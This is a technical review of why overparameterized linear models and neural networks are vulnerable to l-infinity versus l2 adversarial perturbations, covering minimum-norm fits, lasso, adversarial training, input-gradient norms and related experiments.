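| Features m | Ordinary risk | l2 risk, √m | l-infinity risk, √m | l-infinity risk, √(log m) | l-infinity risk, no scaling |
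|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 193 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 524 | 2.9 | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 4,690 | 3.3 | 0.62 |

The gain in accuracy is substantial. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1.1, and the best model with fewer features than training points has roughly 70 features and a risk of about 0.50. But without input scaling, the l-infinity risk falls by more than half between 400 and 20,000 features. As in the weak-features example, accuracy and l-infinity robustness can improve together when the attack budget is fixed relative to each feature.

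### Why the l1 norm stays up

Ribeiro and Schön apply their reasoning about random projections from isotropic features to this model. The growth rates agree, but they have a different cause here. The features vary far more along the d directions set by the hidden variables, where their variance is 1 + m/d, than in every other direction, where it is 1. The row space of the training inputs and the true weights both tend to align with those d directions. At m = 20,000, projecting the true weights onto the row space keeps about 90 per cent of their squared length, while a uniformly random projection would keep 1 per cent.

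The l2 norm of the fitted weights still falls, because the true weights themselves shrink. An appendix to the paper derives them:

β = W(I + WᵀW)⁻¹θ = Wθ/(1 + m/d)

When m is much larger than d, the l2 norm of the true weights is close to √(d/m)‖θ‖₂. It shrinks as m grows because the best predictor relies less on any one reading of a hidden variable when it has more of them. If W spreads the hidden variables over all the features at random, the ratio of the weights' l1 norm to their l2 norm is about 0.8√m. Their l1 norm therefore stays near 0.8√d‖θ‖₂ as m grows, which is 3.6 for d = 20 and ‖θ‖₂ = 1.

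The condition on W also allows the opposite arrangement, in which each hidden variable affects a single feature, multiplied by √(m/d), and the other m − d features are pure noise. Vilucchio and colleagues use a matrix of this form in their study of classifiers. The ordinary risk and the l2 risk are the same as before, because the two arrangements differ only by a rotation of the features. But the true weights have only d nonzero entries, and their l1 norm shrinks as 1/√m, like their l2 norm.

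The fitted weights do not shrink in the same way. Let Z and U be the matrices of hidden variables and reading noise for the n training points. When m is very large, XXᵀ is close to (m/d)(ZZᵀ + dI), and substituting this into the minimum-norm formula gives

β̂ ≈ (d/m)Wθ̂ + Uᵀ(y − Zθ̂)/m

where θ̂ = (ZᵀZ + dI)⁻¹Zᵀy is a least-squares estimate of θ, shrunk slightly toward zero. The first term has the same form as the true weights. The second term fits whatever θ̂ leaves unexplained in the training outputs, and it does so with the reading noise.

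The second term is an isotropic minimum-norm fit to the residuals y − Zθ̂. Its l1 norm therefore levels off at about 0.8‖y − Zθ̂‖₂, which is 3.5 in this set-up, regardless of how W arranges the hidden variables. Even without output noise, it would level off at about 1.1, because the shrinkage in θ̂ leaves part of the signal unexplained.

The next table separates the two causes at m = 20,000 and δ = 0.1, with all entries of θ equal.

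| Features affected by each hidden variable | Weights | l1 norm without scaling | l-infinity risk, no scaling | l-infinity risk, √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | True | 3.6 | 0.41 | 2,570 |
| All | Fitted | 4.8 | 0.62 | 4,690 |
| One | True | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5.1 |
| One | Fitted | 3.7 | 0.47 | 2,780 |

When the information is spread over all the features, even the true weights are vulnerable to a budget that grows as √m. When each hidden variable affects one feature, almost all of the vulnerability comes from training. The fitted model has about 26 times the l1 norm of the true weights, nearly all of it on features that carry no information. Tsipras and colleagues similarly noted that, with limited training data, chance correlations can lead their digit classifier to put weight on useless pixels.

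### Accurate models that are weak against l2 attacks

Fitting noise can also make an accurate model fragile under an l2 attack. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that, unless the noise is small enough, a minimum-norm model that fits it can have nearly optimal ordinary risk but exploding adversarial risk.

The size of the effect depends on T, the combined variance of the many weak features that fit the noise. Weights that fit noise of variance σ² have an l2 norm of about σ√(n/T). In the latent-space model, T is close to m, so this norm falls as features are added. But suppose a million weak features have a combined variance of only 1, with n = 100 and σ = 1. The noise-fitting weights have an l2 norm of about 10, so an l2 attack of size 0.1 can shift the prediction by 1. Without an attack, the same weights add about 0.0001 to the risk,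 because each feature barely varies. The robustness to l2 attacks in Ribeiro and Schön's simulations therefore depends on the added features having enough variance.

### Attacks on the hidden variables

An attacker who changes the hidden variables rather than the features cannot exploit weights on pure noise. Vilucchio and colleagues studied this attacker for classifiers, mainly with consistent attacks, which leave the true label's score unchanged. As they added features, the total error under attack fell, but the attack changed a larger share of examples from correctly to wrongly labelled.

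These findings are compatible because the total error under attack is the error before the attack plus the share of examples that the attack flips from correct to incorrect. Adding features reduced the error before the attack by more than it raised the share flipped. Some of that rise may be because the model classified more examples correctly to begin with, leaving more to flip.

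## Can another training method keep the l1 norm small?

Another training method can keep the l1 norm small, but only if it penalises the l1 norm or something close to it. Ridge regression and gradient descent shrink the weights without making them sparser, so they weaken l2 and l-infinity attacks by the same factor. Lasso and l-infinity adversarial training can produce sparse weights. Their advantage is large when few features matter and the outputs contain little noise, but much smaller when the model has to fit noise exactly.

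### Methods that stay in the row space

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the weights to the training error. It minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖₂² + λ‖b‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As with the minimum-norm rule, any part of b outside the row space would lengthen the weights without improving the fit, so the solution lies in the row space:

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y

For isotropic features and m much larger than n, XXᵀ is close to m times the identity, and the solution is close to a multiple of the minimum-norm solution β̂:

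b ≈ β̂ × m/(m + nλ)

With 100 training points and 10,000 features, a penalty of λ = 100 halves every weight, so the l1 and l2 norms also halve and their ratio stays at about 80. A ridge penalty can change the direction of β̂ as well as its length when XXᵀ is further from a multiple of the identity. But if m is large enough relative to n, nearly every vector in a random row space has about the same norm ratio, so the penalty still can't make the weights sparse.

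Gradient descent that starts from zero also keeps the weights in the row space. In the same approximation, the weights move along a straight line from zero to β̂, so stopping early has the same effect as a ridge penalty.

Shrinking the weights reduces the damage from an l-infinity attack, but it also shrinks the predictions. In the isotropic set-up with n = 100, r = σ = 1 and 10,000 features, multiplying β̂ by any factor between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary risk between 1.995 and about 2, so even shrinking the predictions to zero barely changes the ordinary risk. If the attacker can move each feature by more than about 0.0008 standard deviations, the best factor is zero, so the best ridge model always predicts zero.

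### Penalising the l1 norm

Lasso replaces the squared l2 norm in the ridge penalty with the l1 norm:

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖₂² + λ‖b‖₁

This changes which features receive weight. In ridge regression, the weight on a feature is proportional to the dot product of its training values with the remaining errors y − Xb, which is almost never exactly zero for random data. In lasso, a feature can have a nonzero weight only if the absolute value of that dot product reaches nλ/2.

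In the earlier example, with one training point x = (3, 4) and an output of 15, the minimum-norm solution is (1.8, 2.4), which has an l1 norm of 4.2 and an l2 norm of 3. The exact fit with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 3.75), because a unit of weight on the second feature raises the prediction by 4 and a unit on the first raises it by only 3. This solution is outside the row space, which contains only multiples of (3, 4). Its l1 and l2 norms are both 3.75, so it is more robust to l-infinity attacks and less robust to l2 attacks than the minimum-norm solution. It is no closer to the true weights, which were (5, 0).

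Adversarial training pursues robustness more directly, by fitting the model to training examples that an attacker has already changed in the worst way. For linear regression, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀb| + δ‖b‖_*)²

where ‖b‖_* is the dual norm. This objective is easy to minimise. The absolute error and the norm are both convex functions of the weights, so their weighted sum is convex. Squaring a nonnegative convex function and averaging over examples keeps it convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and Ribeiro and Schön could pass the problem to a standard convex solver.

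The l-infinity version of adversarial training resembles lasso because both objectives combine training errors with the l1 norm of the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted how each weight changes with the penalty or budget, using the ten original measurements in the diabetes data. The curves for the two methods were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some weights to zero. The l2 version was similarly close to ridge regression, except that its weights became exactly zero at large budgets.

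### Small budgets give an exact fit

With more features than training points, a ridge or lasso penalty always leaves some training error and removes it only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Adversarial training can fit the data exactly at a positive budget. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial training objective if and only if the budget δ is at most

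δ̄ = 1/(n‖α̂‖∞)

Here α̂ is a list of n numbers, one per training point. It maximises αᵀy among all α for which Xᵀα has a norm of at most 1, measured in the norm of the attack.

Their example with one training point explains the sharp threshold. Let the output be 1 and the input have an l2 norm of 1, and consider weights b = ax for a between 0 and 1. The error plus the attacker's shift is then

(1 − a) + δa = 1 − (1 − δ)a

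The minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit, if δ is below 1, and at a = 0 if δ is above 1. In the same problem, a ridge penalty gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ and stays below 1 for any positive λ.

With several training points, some budgets give neither the minimum-norm solution nor zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that zero weights are optimal exactly when the budget δ is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator again uses the attack norm. For l2 attacks, α̂ is (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by ‖β̂‖₂, so both thresholds are easy to estimate. With 100 training points, 10,000 isotropic features and normally distributed outputs, training returns the minimum-norm solution up to a budget of about 3.7 and zero weights from about 12.5. For comparison, a typical input has an l2 norm of 100.

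Training against l2 attacks with a budget of 1 or 3 produces exactly the same weights as training without attacks, so the weights are still dense and the model is just as vulnerable to l-infinity attacks. Training against l-infinity attacks with a small budget instead selects the weights with the smallest l1 norm among those that fit the training data exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated isotropic data with 60 training points and 200 features. As they lowered the budget, the training error of the adversarially trained models dropped abruptly to zero at the calculated δ̄, while the errors of ridge and lasso fell gradually. They found the same transition in latent-space data, random features built from the diabetes data, random projections of simulated inputs, and genetic data from wheat.

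They also found that the threshold δ̄ grows relative to the size of the inputs as features are added, and they expected a larger training budget to give a more robust model. But their bound on the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and ordinary risks is δ_test/δ̄ times the root-mean-square training error under attack, where δ_test is the attacker's budget on new data. For an exact fit, that error is δ̄‖β̂‖_*, so δ̄ cancels and the bound is δ_test‖β̂‖_*. A higher threshold is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself. Their direct test is better evidence, since exact fits with the smallest dual norm became more robust to the matching attack as features were added.

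On the wheat data, from 504 plant lines, well-tuned lasso and l-infinity adversarial training had clearly lower ordinary prediction error than the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm when the models used 1,000 genetic features. The three errors became similar as the number of features grew. With many features, the smallest-l1 fit also predicted better than the minimum-norm solution, so a smaller l1 norm did not have to mean lower accuracy.

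### Four training methods on scaled inputs

Ribeiro and Schön tested whether these methods stop the l-infinity risk from growing when the inputs are divided by √m. They used latent-space data with 100 training points, ran each experiment six times, and measured the l1 norm for several penalties and budgets.

| Training method | l1 norm of the weights as features are added |
|---|---|
| Ridge | Grows at every penalty |
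| l2 adversarial training | Grows like ridge below a threshold budget; zero for every m above it |
| Lasso | Falls to zero once m is large enough |
| l-infinity adversarial training | Behaves much like lasso |

They describe the growth under ridge as O(m), but this rate fits the square of the l1 norm. Ridge weights never have a larger l2 norm than the minimum-norm solution, whose l2 norm levels off when the inputs are divided by √m. The l1 norm is at most √m times the l2 norm, so it grows no faster than √m. Its square, which enters the adversarial risk, can grow in proportion to m. O(m) is therefore a valid but loose upper bound on the l1 norm itself.

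In a second experiment, they set both the training budget and the attacker's budget to 0.01 and used λ = 0.01 for ridge and lasso. The l-infinity risk of the lasso and l-infinity-trained models did not keep growing with m. They concluded that a model can avoid brittleness even when the attack budget is mismatched to the input scaling, if training penalises the right norm.

A short argument confirms this for l-infinity adversarial training. With all weights at zero, the training objective equals ‖y‖₂²/n, and the trained weights b can't do worse than that. Since each term of the objective is at least δ²‖b‖₁²,

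δ‖b‖₁ ≤ ‖y‖₂/√n

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square training output, so an attacker with the same budget as the trainer cannot shift a prediction by more than this, however many features there are. For l2 adversarial training, the same argument limits only δ‖b‖₂, so the effect of an l-infinity attack can still grow as √m.

But this robustness may arise because the trained model's weights are all zero. When isotropic inputs are divided by √m, a budget of 0.01 equals 0.1 standard deviations per feature at m = 100 and one standard deviation at m = 10,000. The budget above which l-infinity training returns zero weights falls roughly as √(log m / m). With 100 training points and isotropic features, it drops below 0.01 at about 2,000 features. Beyond that, the l-infinity risk stays flat because the model always predicts zero. For l2 training, the corresponding threshold is about 0.125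 for every m, which explains why the weights in the table are either zero at every m or nonzero at every m.

Ribeiro and Schön give a similar explanation for lasso. As m grows, the scaling makes it harder to fit the data while keeping the l1 penalty small, until keeping the weights small matters more than reducing the training error.

### How small can the l1 norm of an exact fit be?

Choosing the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm still leaves a substantial norm if the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. The lower limit below is derived here, using the duality behind the threshold δ̄. Let b be any exact fit, so that Xb = y. Then

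‖y‖₂² = yᵀXb ≤ ‖Xᵀy‖∞ ‖b‖₁

and therefore

‖b‖₁ ≥ ‖y‖₂²/‖Xᵀy‖∞

If the features are independent standard Gaussian variables, unrelated to the outputs, each entry of Xᵀy is normal with standard deviation ‖y‖₂. The largest of m such entries, in absolute value, averages at most √(2 log 2m)‖y‖₂, by the argument that Ribeiro and Schön use for the l-infinity norm of an input. No exact fit is thus likely to have an l1 norm much below

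‖y‖₂/√(2 log 2m)

For n = 100, m = 10,000 and outputs with variance 1, ‖y‖₂ is about 10, so the lower limit on the l1 norm is about 2.2. The minimum-norm solution has an l1 norm of about 8. Changing the training rule can therefore reduce the effect of an l-infinity attack by a factor of at most about 3.6 while still fitting the data exactly. With a million features, this maximum rises only to about 4.3. The lower limit also grows as √n, like the l1 norm of the minimum-norm solution, so training on more unrelated outputs makes every exact fit more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks.

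The smallest l1 norm that an exact fit can reach is somewhat higher than the limit, which allows for the best conceivable case. An asymptotic calculation based on Gordon's comparison inequality gives about 3.5 for the same n and m. Such a fit uses about 100 features, one for each training point, and has an l2 norm of about 0.48, compared with 0.10 for the minimum-norm solution. Minimising the l1 norm thus makes the model a little more than twice as robust to l-infinity attacks but almost five times as fragile under l2 attacks. It also adds about 0.23 to the ordinary risk on isotropic features, while the minimum-norm solution adds 0.01.

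The same numbers give an upper bound on δ̄, the largest training budget at which l-infinity adversarial training still fits the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that δ̄ times the dual norm of the exact fit, which is the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks, is at most the average absolute output. Here the l1 norm is 3.5 and the average absolute output is 0.8, so δ̄ is at most 0.8/3.5, or about 0.23 standard deviations per feature.

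### When few features matter

The result is very different if the outputs depend on a single feature. Suppose the first feature has a true weight of 1, all others have a true weight of zero, and there is no noise. The largest entry of Xᵀy is then the dot product of y with itself, so the lower limit on the l1 norm is 1. Only the true weights fit the data exactly with an l1 norm this small, because with n = 100 and m = 10,000 the other features' dot products with y are at most about 40 per cent of the largest. Minimising the l1 norm therefore recovers the true weights exactly.

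| Outputs (n = 100, m = 10,000) | Exact fit chosen | l1 norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the inputs, variance 1 | Smallest l2 norm | 8.0 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated to the inputs, variance 1 | Smallest l1 norm | 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Equal to one feature | Smallest l2 norm | 7.9 | 0.10 |
| Equal to one feature | Smallest l1 norm | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the recovered model has an adversarial risk of 0.01. The minimum-norm model has a risk of about 2.9, nearly three times the risk of always predicting zero. The gap between their l1 norms also grows with the number of training examples n, because the minimum-norm model's l1 norm grows as √n while the recovered model's stays at 1.

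Noise reduces this advantage. Adding any exact fit to the noise to the true weights gives an exact fit to the outputs, so the smallest l1 norm among exact fits is at most about 1 + 3.5σ. For σ = 1 this bound is about 4.5, compared with about 11 for the minimum-norm solution. A method that does not have to fit the noise can reach an even smaller l1 norm.

For l-infinity adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the fitted weights have an l1 norm of at most eight times that of the true weights if the budget is greater than

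3‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁

where ε is the noise in the training outputs. This holds for any number of features. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required budget does not depend on the noise level, whereas a comparable guarantee for lasso needs a penalty proportional to it. The required budget grows only as √(log m / n) when the features have a fixed range.

The constant 3 makes the guarantee weak for small training sets. With 100 training points and 10,000 Gaussian features, the required budget is about 1.5 standard deviations per feature. Even in the noiseless single-feature example, training sets every weight to zero once the budget reaches about 1.25, so the guarantee holds but is useless. The required budget falls below that zero-weight threshold only with more than about 150 training points, and noise raises this number. Ribeiro and colleagues also found the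 constant too large on the wheat data. When they replaced it with 0.5 and the unknown noise with random numbers, adversarial training predicted about as well as a lasso whose penalty was chosen by cross-validation, which tests many values on held-out data.

They also show that, with enough training data, the budget needed for their guarantee is greater than δ̄. The guarantee then covers only models with some training error, not those that fit noisy outputs exactly.

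### The cost of fitting noise exactly

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask whether any exact fit to noisy data can be as robust as possible, without restricting the model to be linear. The inputs in their analysis are spread fairly evenly over a cube of fixed dimension, and the true function is smooth. Without an attacker, an exact fit can reach the best possible rate at which the error falls as data are added. With an attacker, they prove that every method whose training errors are all at most τ pays an additional worst-case cost of at least the order of

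E[max (|εᵢ| − τ)₊²]

The maximum runs over the training points the attacker can reach from a new input, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and the expectation also averages over new inputs. An exact fit has τ = 0 and passes through every noisy training output, so the attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point and make the model reproduce that point's noise. With more training data, more points lie within reach and the largest noise among them grows. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

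Linear models that fit noise exactly are also vulnerable, but the attacker exploits the weights that fit the noise. With 10,000 isotropic features, two inputs are typically about 141 apart, so a small perturbation can't reach a training point. If b is an exact fit and β the true weights, b − β fits the noise exactly, and its l1 norm is at least about σ√n/√(2 log 2m). Penalising the l1 norm can reduce this error in the weights but can't remove it while the fit remains exact.

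Earlier results on linear models also support leaving some training error. Peng and Yang cite Donhauser and colleagues (2021), who derived the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm solution and found that regularised versions had lower risk.

### Gradient descent under l-infinity attack

In classification, adversarial training does not always minimise the l1 norm. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies logistic regression trained by gradient descent against an l-infinity attacker with budget δ. It assumes that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly even under attack. The weights then grow without limit, so the question is which direction they approach.

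For any constant step size, they prove that the direction approaches the unit vector w, measured in the l2 norm, that maximises the smallest value of

yᵢxᵢᵀw − δ‖w‖₁

over the training examples, where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The first term measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary, and the second is the attacker's largest shift. The l1 norm influences the result only through that shift. As δ goes to zero, the solution approaches the one that ordinary gradient descent would choose.

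In linear regression, any positive budget below δ̄ yields the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm, because exact fits have no training errors and their loss depends only on the norm term. In logistic regression, the training loss never reaches zero, and a tiny budget has only a tiny effect on the final direction.

One of Feng and Paudice's examples has two training inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and a budget of 1/4. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction (0.89, 0.45), while adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which gives no weight to the second feature. The l1 norm of the unit vector falls from 1.34 to 1, and the l-infinity distance from the nearest training input to the decision boundary rises from 0.42 to 0.5.

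The convergence is slow. In this example, the distance from the final direction after t steps is close to log(log t)/log t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice show that no better general rate is possible. After a realistic amount of training, an adversarially trained classifier can therefore still have some weight on features that it would eventually drop, so its l1 norm may be higher than it would be in the limit.

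## Does the explanation hold for neural networks?

The explanation holds only in part. For a small enough attack, the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input acts like the weights of a linear model. This gradient is usually dense, so an l-infinity attack has a large advantage over an l2 attack with the same budget. In a minimum-norm linear model with isotropic features, the l1 norm of the weights levels off as the number of features grows, but in networks the l1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs, both in theory at initialization and in measurements after training.

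### The input gradient in place of the weights

Let f(x) be a network's output, and let g be its gradient at the input x, a list of m slopes that give the rate at which the output changes with each input. For a small change Δx,

f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + gᵀΔx

This is the linear model's formula with g in place of β. By the same duality argument, an l-infinity attacker can shift the output by about δ‖g‖₁ and an l2 attacker by about δ‖g‖₂. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, linearizes the network and then applies the best l-infinity attack on a linear model, as Ribeiro and Schön note.

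Unlike a linear model's gradient, a network's gradient changes with the input, so the attacker has to compute it for each image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies the average of ‖g‖₁ over many images, taking f to be the training loss.

A large gradient does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to attack. Multiplying all of its output scores by ten multiplies their gradients by ten but changes none of the predicted labels, on clean or attacked inputs. This rescaling also leaves the norm ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ unchanged.

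### Where the approximation breaks down

The approximation ignores curvature. If H is the largest curvature of f within the attacker's reach, the error in the formula is at most H‖Δx‖₂²/2. An l2 attack has length at most δ, so the error is at most Hδ²/2. An l-infinity attack can be as long as δ√m, which raises the bound to Hmδ²/2.

For example, the function x₁² + … + xₘ² has zero gradient at the origin, so the approximation predicts that no attack has any effect there. But an l2 attack of size δ raises the function by δ², and an l-infinity attack of size δ raises it by mδ². With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, those increases are 0.0001 and 1.

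*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) gives 2Hδ/‖g‖₂ < 1 as a sufficient condition for repeated gradient steps to converge to the worst l2 perturbation when the loss is locally convex. The error of the linear formula is then at most a quarter of the effect it predicts. For l-infinity attacks with the same δ and a dense gradient, the bound on this relative error is larger by a factor of about 1.25√m, so the formula may fail at a much smaller budget.

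Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation on CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks with several defences at many strengths and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one. The share of images whose label the attack changed depended almost entirely on the average ‖g‖₁, whichever defence they had used. This is good evidence that the approximation holds for small attacks. Their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is roughly a sixth of the common 8/255.

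Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) give a bound that remains valid for larger attacks. It is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class, divided by the largest dual norm of the difference between their gradients at any input the attack can reach. No change smaller than this bound can switch the label to that rival. For a linear classifier, the gradients are constant and the bound equals the distance to the decision boundary. For a network, the largest gradient difference may be at a point that no successful attack passes through, so a large difference nearby lowers the bound without showing that an attack exists.

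### Gradient norms before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate how the gradient of an untrained network depends on the number of inputs m. They assume a feedforward network of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on otherwise. The main assumptions are:

- Each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of connections into the unit. This is the common "He" initialization.
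- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input has the same pattern of connections to the output.

The slope of an output score with respect to one input is a sum over all active paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the cross terms vanish. Each unit on a path then contributes a factor of 2/k from its weight and 1/2 from its ReLU, or 1/k in total.

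A random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each incoming connection with equal probability, follows a particular path with probability equal to the product of that path's 1/k factors. Every walk ends at some input, so these products add up to 1 over all the paths. The mean squared l2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1, whatever the depth, width or number of inputs. If the inputs all have the same pattern of connections, each slope has a mean square of 1/m and a typical size of 1/√m. The m sizes add up to an l1 norm of order √m, and the gradient of the loss scales in the same way.

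Strictly, a mean square of 1/m only implies that the average l1 norm is at most √m. The norm could be smaller if the gradient had a few very large slopes. The paper gives its results as orders of magnitude, which is reasonable for random weights that treat all the inputs alike.

The next table compares three cases as the number of inputs grows.

| Model | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, minimum-norm, isotropic features | Falls as 1/√m | Constant |
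| Network at initialization | Constant | Grows as √m |
| Linear, fixed average weight (the 2014 argument) | Grows as √m | Grows as m |

The norm ratio grows as √m in all three rows, so the weights or gradient are equally dense in each. Their overall size differs because initialization keeps the variance of the signals constant from layer to layer, which fixes the l2 norm, whereas the minimum-norm rule lets it shrink. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same correction to the 2014 argument, replacing growth in proportion to m with growth as √m.

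Average pooling is an exception. A pooling unit that averages *a* inputs gives each input a weight of 1/*a* instead of a random weight of about 1/√*a*, which divides both gradient norms by √*a*. If a network shrinks the image to one value per channel through pooling alone, the l1 norm of its gradient should not grow with *m*. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, average pooling improved robustness, but by less than predicted. The gradients of these networks were about ten times larger after training than at initialization.

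### Gradient norms after training

The assumptions about the weights no longer hold once training begins, so the growth of the gradient has to be measured. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. Without a defence, the average l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √m, a factor of 8 over this range. The networks also became easier to attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, although their accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

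Splitting each weight equally among the copies of a pixel would have kept the l1 norm constant without reducing accuracy, as with Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier on enlarged digits. The trained networks evidently did not learn such weights.

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent reduced the growth with image size and eventually removed it. Accuracy began to fall only when the growth had nearly disappeared. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same growth when they shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs to several sizes.

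In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of defences, the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across defences. Penalizing either norm reduced both and gave similar accuracy and vulnerability. The near-constant ratio suggests that the networks' gradients stayed about equally dense under both penalties. In a linear model with few relevant features, by contrast, only the l1 penalty makes the weights sparse.

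### Attacks confined to part of the input

Another way to test the gradient formula is to let the attacker change only part of the input. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues confined attacks to a random subspace V of the input space X. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 150,528 input values each, and drew a new subspace for every photograph. Some subspaces allowed changes only to randomly chosen input values, and others were uniformly random.

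With the budget on the horizontal axis, each dimension of V gave a different curve of attack success. The curves for randomly chosen input values nearly coincided when they plotted success against

δ(dim V/dim X)^(1/q)

where q is the dual exponent, 1 for l-infinity attacks and 2 for l2 attacks. They report the same pattern for a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST.

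The exponents follow from the gradient formula. Suppose the attacker can change only k randomly chosen inputs out of m. An l-infinity attacker can shift the output by δ times the sum of the k absolute slopes, which averages (k/m)‖g‖₁, so the exponent is 1. An l2 attacker can shift it by δ times the square root of the sum of the k squared slopes. That sum averages (k/m)‖g‖₂², so the shift is about δ√(k/m)‖g‖₂ and the exponent is 1/2. An attacker limited to 1% of the inputs therefore needs 100 times the l-infinity budget, or 10 times the l2 budget, to have the same effect as one who can change them all.

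For l-infinity attacks, this derivation covers only subspaces spanned by individual input coordinates. In a uniformly random subspace, the attacker can't set each coordinate separately, and a linear model with dense weights would have an exponent close to 1/2 under both norms.

The match between the curves is evidence against very sparse gradients. If a single input determined the output, a random 10% of the inputs would contain it for only one photograph in ten, and the attack would fail on the other nine at any budget. But the gradient need not be fully dense for the curves to match. If it were spread evenly over just 1,000 of the 150,528 inputs, a random 10% of the inputs would contain about 100 of those 1,000, give or take 10, which varies little enough to produce similar curves. The norm ratio would be only about 32, compared with about 310 for a Gaussian gradient.

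Godfrey and colleagues suggest that confining an attack to k dimensions is effectively the same as attacking data with only k dimensions. The minimum-norm linear model is a counterexample. With 100 training points and 10,000 isotropic features, confining an l-infinity attack to 1,000 of the features makes it about 90% less effective. A model retrained on only 1,000 features has almost the same l1 norm as the original, so an attack on it is almost as effective as an unrestricted attack on the original. Godfrey and colleagues hold the network fixed in their experiments, so their results don't show how training responds to extra inputs.

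### When the gradient becomes concentrated

The density of a network's gradient can also change during training. Mehouachi and Jabari measure it with a participation ratio, adapted from a measure in quantum mechanics of how many states an electron occupies:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ is the square of the norm ratio, so it lies between 1 and m. For a Gaussian gradient on the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 1,960. Under the linear formula, the angle between the best l2 and l-infinity attacks has cosine √(PR₁/m). This angle is about 37 degrees for a Gaussian gradient and almost 90 degrees for a gradient with only one nonzero slope.

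They used the ratio to study catastrophic overfitting, a failure of fast adversarial training. To save computation, fast methods attack each training image with a single FGSM step. Sometimes the network suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with several steps and resists only the single step. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. A network trained at 4/255 did not fail this way and kept 61.6% accuracy under attack at that budget.

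PR₁ dropped sharply when the failure began. A concentrated gradient might be a problem because FGSM moves every input coordinate by the full budget, even where the slope is close to zero. If only a few slopes matter, most of the step's length adds little to the loss under the linear approximation, but it still moves the image far enough for curvature to matter. The single step may then approximate the worst attack poorly.

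The timing alone does not show that concentration causes the failure, and Mehouachi and Jabari say that confirming the link requires more experiments. They also observed that training against l2 attacks did not fail, but their l2 budget was 32/255 and their l-infinity budget was 8/255. An l-infinity attack with that budget can have a Euclidean length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the l2 budget, so the l2 training may have been stable because its attacks were shorter.

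Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy chooses the attack norm for each image and moves it closer to l2 when the gradient is concentrated. At 8/255 it prevented the failure and gave 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another method, which adds random noise to the images, reached 41.7%, so preventing the failure does not require measuring concentration. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that strong enough noise tends to raise PR₁, but in their proof they add the noise to the gradient, not to the image.

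### Photographs at higher resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published the broadest test of input dimension among these studies. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks across four architectures, using ordinary training and three kinds of defence for each architecture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an l2 attacker needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

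Between the smallest and largest image sizes, the mean squared change fell for the most robust network by a factor of about 6 on food, 15 on seeds and more than 20 on AI-generated images. But the mean squared change is the squared l2 norm divided by the number of input values, and that number grows by a factor of 39 over the same range. If the mean squared change falls by a factor of less than 39, the attacker needs a larger l2 budget on the larger images. The table below converts some of their results into l2 lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

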